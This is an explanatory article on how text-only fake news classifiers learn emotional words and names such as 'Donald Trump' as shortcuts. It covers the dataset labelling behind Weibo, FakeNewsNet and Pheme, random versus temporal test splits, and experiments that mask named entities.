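# Emotional words and names as shortcuts in fake news classifiers

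## How a classifier learns to label news from its words

A fake news classifier, which most papers call a "detector", is a program that takes the text of a news item and returns the probability that the item is fake. Researchers train it on thousands of older items that people have marked as real or fake. Platforms want such programs because far more items circulate than fact-checkers can read. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) deployed their classifier from *Generalizing to the Future* in a Chinese system that handles thousands of suspicious posts a day.

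Some classifiers also use images, readers' comments or the path a story takes through a social network. A classifier that uses only text has no access to the events the text describes. Emotional words and entity words matter a great deal to how it labels news. Emotional words, such as "murdered" or "amazing", express or provoke feeling. Entity words are the names of people, places, organisations and products. Training can lead a classifier to depend on either kind because it predicts the label in the training data, even when it has no bearing on whether a report is true. Researchers then call it a shortcut.

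### From text to probability

The program first cuts the text, including any names, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder then turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Many of these studies use BERT as the encoder, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018 after training it to fill in missing words in a very large body of text. BERT gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it, so "Apple" in a story about phones gets different numbers from "apple" in a recipe.

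In the BERT classifier that Zhu and colleagues tested, the program averages the token vectors and passes the average through a small neural network, which outputs a single number, the logit. A logit can take any value. The sigmoid function squeezes it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and a logit of −2.2 gives about 0.1. Here, 1 means fake and 0 means real, so the classifier labels an article fake when the probability is high, usually above 0.5.

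Researchers rarely give a classifier the full text of a long article. Zhu and colleagues cut every text at 170 tokens, although the articles in their English dataset averaged 606 tokens, so the classifier labeled many of those articles from their opening alone.

### Why training favours any word that predicts the label

Before training, the numbers inside the classifier (its weights) produce useless guesses. Training adjusts them to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is −log(p) for a fake item and −log(1 − p) for a real one, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the item being fake. For a fake item, the loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty.

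The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, where y is the true label, 1 for fake and 0 for real. During training, each fake item therefore pushes its own logit up and each real item pushes its own logit down, more strongly the further the prediction is from the label.

In an invented example, the training data contain ten fake and ten real news items. A politician called Marlow appears in nine of the fake items and one of the real ones, while the word "hospital" appears in five of each. A simple classifier has one weight per word, and its logit is a baseline plus the weights of the words present. The baseline and all the weights start at zero, so the classifier initially gives every item a 0.5 probability of being fake.

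In the first step, the nine fake items that name Marlow each push the name's weight up by 0.5, and the one real item pushes it down by 0.5, for a net push of 4. The pushes on "hospital" cancel. If the classifier uses only the name, training settles where the predicted probability matches the share of fake items, which is 0.9 for items that name Marlow and 0.1 for the rest. This requires a baseline of about −2.2 and a weight of about 4.4 for the name. The average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33, a large improvement in the quantity that training minimizes.

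Suppose a genuine article then reports that Marlow has opened a hospital. Its logit is −2.2 + 4.4 = 2.2, so the classifier labels it fake with a probability of 0.9. The calculation takes no account of the hospital, its opening or any evidence for the report. The loss also has no term for why the name and the label occurred together, so the weight would be the same whether one hoaxer wrote all nine fake items or a fact-checking site took a special interest in Marlow that year.

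The name also weakens what the classifier learns from other clues. Once it has raised a fake item's score to 0.9, that item's push on the weights is only 0.1, a fifth of what it was at the start. Any better clue in the same item, such as a missing source or an impossible date, then has much less influence on the weights. An easy word learned early can therefore keep the classifier from learning a clue that is harder to pick up but more durable.

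BERT has no single weight for each word, but its training starts from the same slope and passes it back through all the layers of the encoder. BERT can in principle learn that a name matters only in certain contexts, but training does little to push it that way if the name alone already predicts the label. Zhu and colleagues report that 97% of the posts naming Donald Trump in their 2010–2017 training set were real, and they argue that a model trained on that set tends to predict "real" for such posts because doing so lowers the training loss.

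Cao, Metzger and Zafarani (2026), in *Fake News Theories*, gave a standard classifier only TF-IDF scores, which count each word in an article and give extra weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.955, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen fake item as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one 95.5% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Cao and colleagues suggest that the scores may capture words, topics, names and stylistic habits specific to the dataset. They did not separate these, so the result shows that words are enough to do well on a benchmark, but not which words the classifier relies on.

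### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns to use whatever separates the two classes in its training data, so what it learns depends heavily on how the dataset's makers assigned articles to them. Some relied on fact-checkers who judged individual stories, while others rated each outlet and gave all its articles the same label.

"The Weibo dataset" can mean any of several overlapping collections of posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. The fake posts are generally ones that Weibo's moderators ruled to be misinformation, while the origin of the real posts varies. In *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) extended an older collection, Weibo-16, into Weibo-20 by adding newer fake posts and real posts confirmed by NewsVerify, a checking service. Weibo21, introduced in *MDFEND* (2022), took its fake and real posts from the same two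 sources. Studies that combine text with images often use another set, described in *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (2019), whose real posts were verified by China's Xinhua News Agency. In *Zoom Out and Observe*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2022) merged several earlier sets and added newly verified posts, for a total of 39,066 posts from 2010 to 2021. Zhu and colleagues used the posts from that collection dated up to 2018.

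The main English source is FakeNewsNet (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018), which has two parts. PolitiFact covers American politics, and its labels come from the journalists and experts of the fact-checking site of that name. GossipCop covers celebrity news, and its labels come from two sources. The GossipCop site scored stories from 0 to 10, and Shu and colleagues counted those below 5 as fake. Because the site mostly published debunkings, they collected real stories from one entertainment outlet, E! Online, and assumed that everything it published was real.

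That choice lets a classifier learn shortcuts, because any phrase or habit peculiar to E! Online will predict "real". Publishers separate the classes very well in this dataset. When Cao and colleagues gave a classifier the publisher's identity alongside ten measures of the text, the publisher accounted for 97.2% of the total importance it assigned to its inputs on GossipCop. They warn that this does not prove a source's credibility is the best guide to truth, since publishers may simply correlate with the labels in some benchmarks.

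The fake articles in GossipCop also contain some noise, because Shu and colleagues found them through searches that can return the wrong article. The site did not link to the stories it debunked, so they removed words such as "NOT" from its headlines and searched for the original stories with the remaining words.

LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) relies most heavily on labelling by source. It labels whole articles as satire, hoaxes, propaganda or trusted news according to the outlet that published them, and no one checked the articles individually.

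The Twitter dataset comes from MediaEval, a benchmark competition on verifying images and video in social media posts. It holds thousands of tweets but only about 500 distinct images, so many tweets concern the same picture and event. Published counts differ. *SEMI-FND* (2022) lists 9,596 fake and 6,225 real tweets, while *Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) lists 6,026 fake and 7,898 real.

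Pheme is a collection of rumours, many of which turned out to be true. For *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015), Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues followed nine news events with a team of journalists, who marked widely shared tweets as rumour or non-rumour. The paper defines a rumour as a circulating story that is credible but hard to verify. Of the 330 rumour threads in the first release, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 stayed unverified, according to *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads* (2017). Chen and colleagues used a larger version covering five of the events, and relabelled all rumours as fake and all non-rumours as real. A classifier trained on those labels learns to spot stories that were unconfirmed when people shared them, rather than false ones. Chen and colleagues also appear to have swapped the two class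 sizes in their summary of the data, since they list 3,830 fake items where *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (2016) has 3,830 non-rumours.

| Dataset | Content | Period | Fake | Real | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo-16, duplicates removed | Chinese posts | 2010–2014 | 1,355 | 2,351 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Weibo-20 | Chinese posts | 2010–2018 | 3,161 | 3,201 | Zhang and colleagues |
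| Weibo, 2010–2018 selection | Chinese posts | 2010–2018 | 3,814 | 12,535 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Weibo21 | Chinese posts | 2014–2021 | 4,488 | 4,640 | *MDFEND* |
| Weibo with images | Chinese posts | 2012–2016 | 4,749 | 4,779 | *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* |
| PolitiFact | US politics | up to 2018 | 432 | 624 | Shu and colleagues |
| GossipCop | Celebrity news | 2000–2018 | 5,323 | 16,817 | Shu and colleagues |
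| Twitter (MediaEval) | Tweets with images | up to 2015 | 9,596 | 6,225 | *SEMI-FND* |
| Pheme, five events | Tweets on breaking news | 2014–2015 | 1,972 (rumours) | 3,830 (non-rumours) | *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* |

### Counting the errors

A classifier can miss a fake item or flag a genuine one, and different measures capture these two mistakes. Recall is the share of fake items that the classifier catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the classifier flags.

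Zhu and colleagues tested their models on ten months of posts from a working system, 30,977 real and 774 fake. A classifier that caught 80% of the fakes with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the maximum they set for practical use, would flag about 619 fake posts and 3,098 genuine ones. Its recall would be 0.80, but its precision would be only 0.17, meaning that about five out of six flagged posts would be genuine.

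Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, does not show this. The imagined classifier has an accuracy of 0.90, while a program that called every post real would score 0.98. For this reason most papers also report macro F1. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Macro F1 averages the scores for the fake and real classes, and each counts equally however rare it is. The imagined classifier has a macro F1 of 0.61, and the program that calls everything real has 0.49. Macro F1 still combines the two kinds of mistake in one number, so it can improve even when a classifier flags more genuine articles than before.

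### Random, temporal and out-of-domain tests

Researchers divide a dataset into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. The score depends heavily on how they divide the data.

In a random split, researchers shuffle all the items before dividing them, so the training and test sets cover the same months and often the same events. Zhang and colleagues note that most work in the field does this. A name associated with fake items in the training set will then usually be associated with fake items in the test set too, so a classifier that relies on the name scores well. Near-duplicates worsen this problem. When Zhang and colleagues removed them from Weibo-16, the number of fake posts fell from 2,312 to 1,355, while the real posts had no duplicates. In the original version, the names in a much-copied hoax therefore counted several times in training,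 and copies of the same hoax could appear again in the test set.

A temporal split orders items by date, so that the classifier trains on older news and is tested on newer news. This is closer to actual use, where a classifier can only learn from past news. Zhang and colleagues held back the newest 20% of Weibo-20 as the test set, and BERT's macro F1 was 0.722, against 0.900 with a random split. Zhu and colleagues trained on items up to 2017 and drew both the validation and test sets at random from 2018. Their split is slightly less strict, because they could choose settings using news from the same year as the test set.

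An out-of-domain test changes the topic or the source, and may also change the date. Training on PolitiFact and testing on GossipCop is one example, and training on four of Pheme's events and testing on the fifth is a milder one. Many methods described as "cross-domain" still need some examples from the new topic or source, as *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing* (2023) points out, but a classifier has none on the day a new topic breaks.

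## When a word is evidence and when it is a shortcut

Whether a classifier should use a name like Marlow, the politician in the invented example above, depends on why the name was correlated with the label in the training data and whether the correlation will continue.

### What the terms mean

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that a sound solution to the task would not use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field's terms, illustrates this with a program that sorts photographs into land birds and waterbirds. Waterbirds usually have water behind them in the real world, so that link is not specific to the dataset. If only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, the link comes from how someone collected the pictures. The link between Marlow's name and the fake label could have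 either origin. Hoaxers may favour the politician as a subject, or the dataset's makers may have taken their Marlow stories from a site that publishes only debunkings.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, which they called shortcut learning. A shortcut in this sense is a spurious correlation in the data that the trained classifier uses, and that causes errors once the data change.

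A word can be strongly associated with one label without the model relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's probability changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten suspect patterns, and RoBERTa, a closely related model, relied on six. In a separate test on sentiment, they found no pattern that the classifiers exploited.

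Dataset bias occurs when the way data is collected makes it differ from the news the classifier will be used on. One example is taking all of GossipCop's real stories from one outlet. A confounder is a common cause of the word and the label. An election, for instance, may lead everyone to write more about Marlow and hoaxers to write more hoaxes. The name will then be correlated with the fake label across the whole dataset, even if it is no more common in fake items than in real ones in any single month. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) identifies the news outlet and the date as confounders in datasets of this kind.

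Distribution shift is a change in the data between training and use, such as when an election ends or the classifier is used on news from another country. The classifier learns the shortcut during training, and the shortcut leads to errors when the data change.

Researchers rarely apply these terms so strictly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find out why each called a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers a reason was that the correlation would not carry over to new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it did harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Only 4% used the statistical definition, which is that the link is not causal. People who disagree about whether a name is a shortcut may therefore be using different definitions.

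### The argument against relying on a word

The case against using a name or an emotional word has three premises:

1. The word is commoner in the fake training items than in the real ones.
2. Whether a report is true does not depend on the word.
3. The association between the word and the label changes over time or between sources.

The conclusion is that a classifier should not rely on the word.

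Counting can settle whether the word is commoner in fake items, provided that the counts are large enough. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test. Let n be the number of items containing the word, p the share of them that are fake, and p₀ the share expected if the word made no difference. Then

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

measures how far the word departs from chance. Marlow appears in ten items, nine of them fake, in a dataset that is half fake, which gives a z of 2.5. That would be fairly convincing for a name chosen in advance. But anyone who scans a whole vocabulary will find some lopsided words by luck. Gardner and colleagues scanned 28,000 words in one dataset, and their correction for luck puts the bar at about 5. Ninety fake items out of a hundred would clear it easily, with a z of 8. So would a common word that appears in 10,000 items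 of which only 53% are fake, with a z of 6.

Collecting more data does not help if the method of collection stays the same. Gardner and colleagues model a collector who starts from balanced data and discards a share r of the items that pair a given word with one label. The other label then makes up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining items with that word. If the collector drops half of the genuine Marlow stories, 67% of the remaining ones will be fake, and a larger dataset will only give a more precise estimate of that 67%.

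### Does the truth of a report depend on the word?

Gardner and colleagues make the most sweeping claim, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in language understanding. A film review containing "amazing" is usually positive, but the word can also appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader does not judge by it alone. They accept relying on the word when the aim is only to classify reviews accurately, but object when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language. A fake news classifier is a practical tool, so their argument does not by itself rule out using names.

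Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that such correlations are not all alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" would make it negative. Eisenstein therefore distinguishes informativeness, which means that a word predicts the label, from invariance, which means that changing the word would not change the label.

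A word can predict a label without affecting it, and the reverse is also possible. In Eisenstein's toy model of reviews, one number sets how strongly pizza is associated with praise and sushi with complaints. When it is 0.5, about 75% of pizza reviews and 25% of sushi reviews are positive, although swapping the dish never changes a reviewer's opinion. Conversely, if half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither "delicious" nor "isn't" predicts the label on its own, yet changing either one reverses the meaning. Word counts therefore can't show whether a label depends on a word, and Eisenstein concludes that finding out requires knowledge of the task.

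In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) express the distinction as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would produce the first example's label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so Joshi and colleagues call it irrelevant. The word "not" is necessary but not sufficient, because a reader needs both it and the words around it to determine the label.

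These ideas come mostly from tasks in which the text alone determines the label, whereas the truth of a news report also depends on the world. If "Marlow opened a hospital on Monday" is true, replacing "Marlow" with another politician's name almost certainly makes it false, so the name is necessary to the label "real". Putting "Marlow" into a true report about someone else will usually make that report false too, so by the formula of Joshi and colleagues the name is also close to sufficient for "fake". Any other wrong name would have the same effect, so the formula does not identify anything special about "Marlow".

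The premise that truth does not depend on the word is thus wrong as stated, at least for names. A report's truth depends on whether the named person did what it claims, not on how many earlier hoaxes used the name. This more careful premise is hard to dispute and is enough for the argument.

Many emotional words fit the original premise better, since removing a word like "crazy" from an article usually doesn't change what it claims. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that positive or negative emotion does not cause a report to be true or false. Their evidence is that fake and real items in the Pheme dataset have similar distributions of sentiment. This is weak support, because it shows only that sentiment is uninformative in that dataset. Under Eisenstein's distinction, whether truth depends on sentiment is a separate question.

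### The word-swap test

A simple way to test whether a classifier uses a word is to replace the word and run the classifier again. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the ideal behind such tests. Let Z be a property that should not matter, such as which actor a film review mentions, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

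*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, in which an edit should not change the prediction, from sensitivity tests, in which a small edit should flip it. Wang and Culotta (2020) point out in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* that the name "Spielberg" is correlated with positive film reviews but does not itself express approval, so replacing it in a review is an invariance test. Replacing a name in a news report may change whether the report is true, so the correct prediction may change too.

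*An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (2022) describes edits of this second kind, which replaced political names or negated sentences. Most of the classifiers' labels stayed the same. Negation usually reverses the meaning of a sentence, yet it raised the score for "fake" only slightly. Swapping names had more effect, which suggests that these classifiers responded more to particular words than to what the sentences claimed. *SoK* (2023) reports a similar failure. A classifier was about 73% accurate on Reuters excerpts and 67% accurate on *New York Times* excerpts. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, after the researchers edited half of the articles in each set.

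A classifier given only text can't be expected to pass such tests in general, because the text alone doesn't establish who opened the hospital. If its prediction changes when the name does, it uses the name, but the change doesn't show which prediction was right. A fairer test would use pairs of reports whose truth someone has checked separately. If Marlow and a rival voted for the same bill, two sentences reporting their votes are both true and differ only in the name. Any gap between the scores then comes from what the classifier learned about the names.

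### Does the association change?

According to Eisenstein, we should expect change because how often people use words together varies between settings much more readily than what the words mean. "Delicious" will remain a word of praise, but "pizza" may appear with praise less often if a town loses its taste for it. A name's link with fake news also depends on how often the two appear together, so hoaxers, editors and fact-checkers can all change it.

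*Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement* (González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues, 2025) also provides some direct evidence. Replacing names and cleaning the text in other ways before training raised performance on outside datasets by 65.78% on average, with no significant loss on the original data. We would expect such a gain if the names' associations did not carry over to those datasets, although the other cleaning may account for part of it.

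Wan and colleagues tested what happens when an association reverses. They trained classifiers on data in which, for example, most fake items were negative in tone and most real ones positive, then tested them on data with the opposite pattern. DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, was 31.0% accurate on Pheme, compared with 89.7% after training on a random sample of the same size. On PolitiFact, its accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 90.0%. Because the researchers created the reversal themselves, these results show how much a reversal can lower accuracy but not how often reversals occur.

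The premise also needs limits. Bell and Wang note that no correlation holds under every conceivable change in the data, so requiring complete stability would rule out every clue. For a fake news classifier, the changes that matter are later months, new events and other outlets. Only some words will keep their associations through all of these, so the premise has to be checked word by word.

### The base-rate objection

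A name's history may be evidence of whether a report is true, even if that history doesn't make the report true or false. An editor who has seen fifty hoaxes about one politician can reasonably be more suspicious of the next story about that politician.

Suppose that 25% of items are fake, and that a name occurs in 5% of fake items and 1% of real ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an item with the name is fake is

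(0.25 × 0.05) / (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.01) = 0.625

The name raises the chance that the article is fake from 25% to 62.5%, so a classifier that ignores it loses useful information. If the two rates then swap, perhaps because the politician has won office and gets daily newspaper coverage, the same name lowers the chance from 25% to 6.25%.

| Per 10,000 items | Fake items with the name | Real items with the name | Chance of fake |
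|---|---|---|---|
| During training | 125 | 75 | 62.5% |
| After the rates swap | 25 | 375 | 6.25% |

The name should add 1.6 to the logit during training and subtract 1.6 afterwards, but a classifier with fixed weights goes on adding 1.6. If the name alone decides the label, the classifier flags 125 fakes and 75 genuine items during training, then 25 fakes and 375 genuine items afterwards.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, defend a view close to the objection. They argue that readers constantly rely on default assumptions, such as who is currently president, because texts leave so much unsaid, and that removing every such correlation from the training data would remove this knowledge too. But they acknowledge that their own examples go out of date, and a default is useful only while it remains true.

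The name's value as evidence depends on how confident one is that the old rates still hold. If the old and the swapped rates are equally likely, the name occurs on average in 3% of fake items and 3% of real ones, so it is no evidence and the chance that the item is fake stays at 25%. The name alone raises that chance above 50% only if one is more than 87.5% sure that the old rates still apply. The objection therefore holds for a name with a recent, well-measured record, but not for one whose record comes from a dataset several years old.

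Updating the record would be better than trusting or discarding it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that a classifier can sometimes do this without new labels, if it has another clue whose link with the truth stays the same. Suppose that clue classifies 80% of fake items and 80% of real items correctly. After the swap, it will mark as fake 20 of the 25 fake items with the name and 75 of the 375 real ones, or 23.75% of the total. Correcting for its known error rates gives (0.2375 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.0625, which is the true share of fake items among those with the name (25 of 400).

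This works only if the clue is wrong equally often in items that mention the name and items that don't. That is doubtful in news, where hoaxes about famous people may be more carefully made than others. It also requires many recent items that mention the name, and few are available on the first day of a story.

Without such updating, making a classifier ignore a shortcut involves a trade-off. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether shoppers would find a product review helpful, using data in which they had tied helpfulness to the review's star rating. When they reversed that link in the test data, the ordinary classifier did worse than chance. Classifiers trained to ignore the rating were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set, but lost less accuracy as the link changed.

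### Hard cases

A true report of a massacre has to use a word like "massacre" or "killed". Such words may be more common in hoaxes, but deleting them would also remove what the report claims. They resemble the necessary features described by Joshi and colleagues, who found that removing such a feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. Veitch and colleagues also prove that a classifier made invariant to some property can lose information that would have helped in every setting. Ideally, the classifier would use "massacre" to work out what the report claims without treating the word itself as a sign of fakery, but training on labels alone does nothing to separate these two uses.

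Whether a satirical tone is evidence or a shortcut depends on what the label means. An absurd or exaggerated tone is relevant evidence if the task is to recognise satire, because it is part of what makes a piece satirical. But if the task is to find false reports and the dataset's makers have counted satire as fake, the tone becomes a shortcut that will count against a genuine but colourful article. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point with its bird example, where the background would be the relevant feature if the task were to classify birds by habitat.

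The hardest case is a person who has been a constant target of hoaxes for years. The association between the name and fake news may not change, in which case one premise of the argument fails and the base-rate objection is at its strongest. But in the example above, even before the rates swap, a classifier that decides by the name flags all 75 genuine items that mention it. That is only 1% of all genuine news, but 100% of genuine news about that person. Someone already targeted by hoaxes would also have true reports about them labelled fake. Bell and Wang class this kind of reason as harm, and it applies even if the statistics are accurate.

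Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting a model abstain when the text does not contain enough information to decide. They gave a sentiment classifier a sentence saying only that a film had, to the writer's great surprise, been different from what the writer expected. The classifier labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of words like "great". A fake news classifier similarly lacks information when it has little except a name to use. A platform could use the name to decide which items fact-checkers read first, and base the label on evidence about the report itself.

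## Names of people, places and organisations

A name's past association with fake or real news is useful evidence only while that association holds. Zhu and colleagues measured what share of the Weibo posts naming each of ten entities in their data were fake, both in the training years (2010–2017) and in the test year (2018).

| Entity | Fake, 2010–2017 | Fake, 2018 | Posts, 2010–2017 | Posts, 2018 |
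|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 51% | 32% | 543 | 197 |
| Hong Kong | 73% | 27% | 212 | 59 |
| Nanjing | 69% | 8% | 158 | 51 |
| Apple | 62% | 74% | 66 | 86 |
| Samsung | 65% | 11% | 54 | 9 |
| Donald Trump | 3% | 67% | 29 | 144 |
| Jack Ma | 57% | 30% | 28 | 10 |
| McDonald's | 54% | 100% | 24 | 53 |
| Huawei | 0% | 23% | 21 | 43 |
| Lionel Messi | 0% | 89% | 8 | 95 |

The fake share rose from 3% to 67% for Donald Trump and from 0% to 89% for Lionel Messi. The early figures are based on very few posts, with one fake out of 29 for Trump and none out of eight for Messi. About 25% of all the training posts were fake, so eight posts containing a name unrelated to the label would include no fakes about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the fake share is 0% to 18% for Trump and 0% to 37% for Messi, compared with 47% to 55% for Beijing, which has 543 posts. The uncertainty is probably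 larger than these intervals suggest, since several posts can repeat one story. Even so, the 2018 figures for Trump and Messi are so much higher that chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

The names with the largest reversals are also too rare to have much influence on training. Trump appears in 0.3% of the training posts and Messi in 0.08%, compared with 5.3% for Beijing. This weakens the argument that training on these posts would teach a classifier to label stories about Trump as real.

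The fake share of all posts fell slightly between the two periods, from 25% to 20%. Five of the ten names (Beijing, Hong Kong, Apple, Jack Ma and McDonald's) had an above-average fake share in both periods, though Hong Kong's was only just above average in 2018. Trump and Messi moved from below average to above it, while Nanjing and Samsung moved from above to below. Huawei moved from below average to roughly average. Zhu and colleagues call the ten entities typical but give no rule for choosing them, so the counts show that a name's association with fake or real posts can reverse within a year, but not how often this happens.

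### Finding the words that lean one way

Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, searched four whole datasets for associations between names and the labels "real" and "fake". They use the term "diachronic bias" for the bias that arises when a dataset comes from one period, so that a classifier learns the names in the news at the time and misclassifies later stories.

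| Dataset | Content | Period | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFC | Claims from fact-checking sites | 2007–2015 | 3,803 | 4,058 |
| Horne17 | Articles on the US election | 2016 | 128 | 123 |
| Celebrity | Celebrity news articles | 2016–2017 | 250 | 250 |
| Constraint | Social media posts on COVID-19 | 2020 | 5,600 | 5,100 |

They scored every pair of neighbouring words by its local mutual information (LMI) with each label:

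LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is a word pair and l is a label, such as "fake". Of all the word pairs in the dataset, p(w, l) is the share that are w and occur in an item with label l. p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that are in items with label l, and p(l) is the same share for all word pairs. The logarithm is positive if w is overrepresented in items with label l, and multiplying by p(w, l) gives common pairs more weight.

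Suppose half of a dataset's million word pairs come from fake posts, and "donald trump" occurs 863 times, 846 of them in fake posts. Then p(l | w) is 0.98, the logarithm of 0.98 / 0.5 is 0.673, and the LMI is 0.000846 × 0.673, or 569 millionths. I invented these counts, but 569 millionths is the value that Murayama and colleagues report for "donald trump" in Constraint, where 98% of the pair's occurrences were in fake posts.

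Only 52% of the occurrences of "has been" in Constraint were in fake posts, but the pair has the same LMI because it is much more common. A high LMI therefore identifies a pair that is useful in training, even if the pair does not occur mostly under one label. The table lists the four pairs with the highest LMI for each label and the percentage of each pair's occurrences that had that label. In Constraint, "url" and "@user" stand for links and usernames.

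| Dataset | Leaning fake | Leaning real |
|---|---|---|
| MultiFC | health care (64%), barack obama (69%), president barack (70%), scott walker (81%) | mitt romney (69%), if you (70%), rhode island (75%), new jersey (67%) |
| Horne17 | donald trump (42%), hillary clinton (50%), i think (68%), united states (51%) | trump has (82%), national security (88%), would be (72%), people who (89%) |
| Celebrity | has been (55%), do think (80%), an insider (88%), brad pitt (63%) | i think (90%), i don't (95%), they were (70%), i had (94%) |
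| Constraint | a video (100%), donald trump (98%), has been (52%), url donaldtrump (100%) | url url (77%), rt @user (93%), total number (98%), more than (89%) |

Murayama and colleagues conclude that people's names tend to go with the fake label and common phrases with the real one. There are exceptions, such as Mitt Romney in MultiFC. Trump's name is associated with both labels. In Horne17, the word pair "donald trump" ranks first for the fake label, even though only 42% of its occurrences were in fake articles. This can happen because fake articles made up an even smaller share of the dataset's text. In the same dataset, 82% of the occurrences of "trump has" and 94% of those of "mr. trump" were in real articles. Some newspapers use "Mr." as a matter of house style, so "mr. trump" may indicate the outlet more than the subject.

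FakeNewsNet has a similar pattern. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* describes a simple classifier that used only the words in the dataset's headlines. Its strongest words for the unreliable class included "trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", while those for the reliable class included "season" and "awards". The last two are consistent with GossipCop's real stories all coming from one entertainment outlet. The classifier was about 78% accurate, and a BERT model that also used the article text reached only 81%.

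### Hiding names to test whether they are shortcuts

Counts like these do not establish that a classifier relies on names. Murayama and colleagues tested this by masking (deleting or replacing) names before training and testing BERT. If names are shortcuts, masking should lower accuracy only slightly on the original dataset and raise it on others. If names are lasting evidence, masking should lower accuracy on all the datasets. If BERT does not use names, masking should make little difference on any of them.

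The researchers used a name-recognition program to find the names and tried five ways of masking them. Three used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to replace a person's name with an office the person had held or, if there was none, an occupation. "Barack Obama" in 2015 and "Donald Trump" in 2020 could then both become "President of the United States". The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on MultiFC. Those in the last column were trained only on claims from 2012–2015.

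| Method | People's names | Other names | MultiFC, random split | Constraint | Celebrity | MultiFC, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | Keep | Keep | 0.681 | 0.530 | 0.660 | 0.639 |
| NE Del | Delete | Delete | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| Basic NER | Replace with "PER" | Replace with type, such as "LOC" | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.639 |
| WikiD | Replace with office or occupation | Keep | 0.675 | 0.689 | 0.590 | 0.664 |
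| WikiD+Del | Replace with office or occupation | Delete | 0.660 | 0.669 | 0.660 | 0.671 |
| WikiD+NER | Replace with office or occupation | Replace with type | 0.660 | 0.667 | 0.520 | 0.644 |

Within MultiFC, masking lowered scores by at most 2.5 percentage points. The changes within the other datasets were also mostly small. The largest, a fall from 0.746 to 0.640 on Horne17, amounts to about five articles in a test set of roughly 50.

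On Constraint, the unmasked classifier had an accuracy of 0.530, barely better than the score of about 0.52 from calling every post real. Replacing people's names with their offices raised accuracy to 0.689, as the shortcut explanation predicts. But deleting every name already raised it to 0.664, so most of the gain came from removing the names rather than adding their offices.

How names are masked can matter as much as whether they are masked. When Murayama and colleagues trained a classifier on the Celebrity dataset and tested it on Constraint, deleting names raised accuracy from 0.583 to 0.763, while replacing them with type labels lowered it to 0.568. Both methods remove the same names, so some of the difference must come from how they change the rest of the text.

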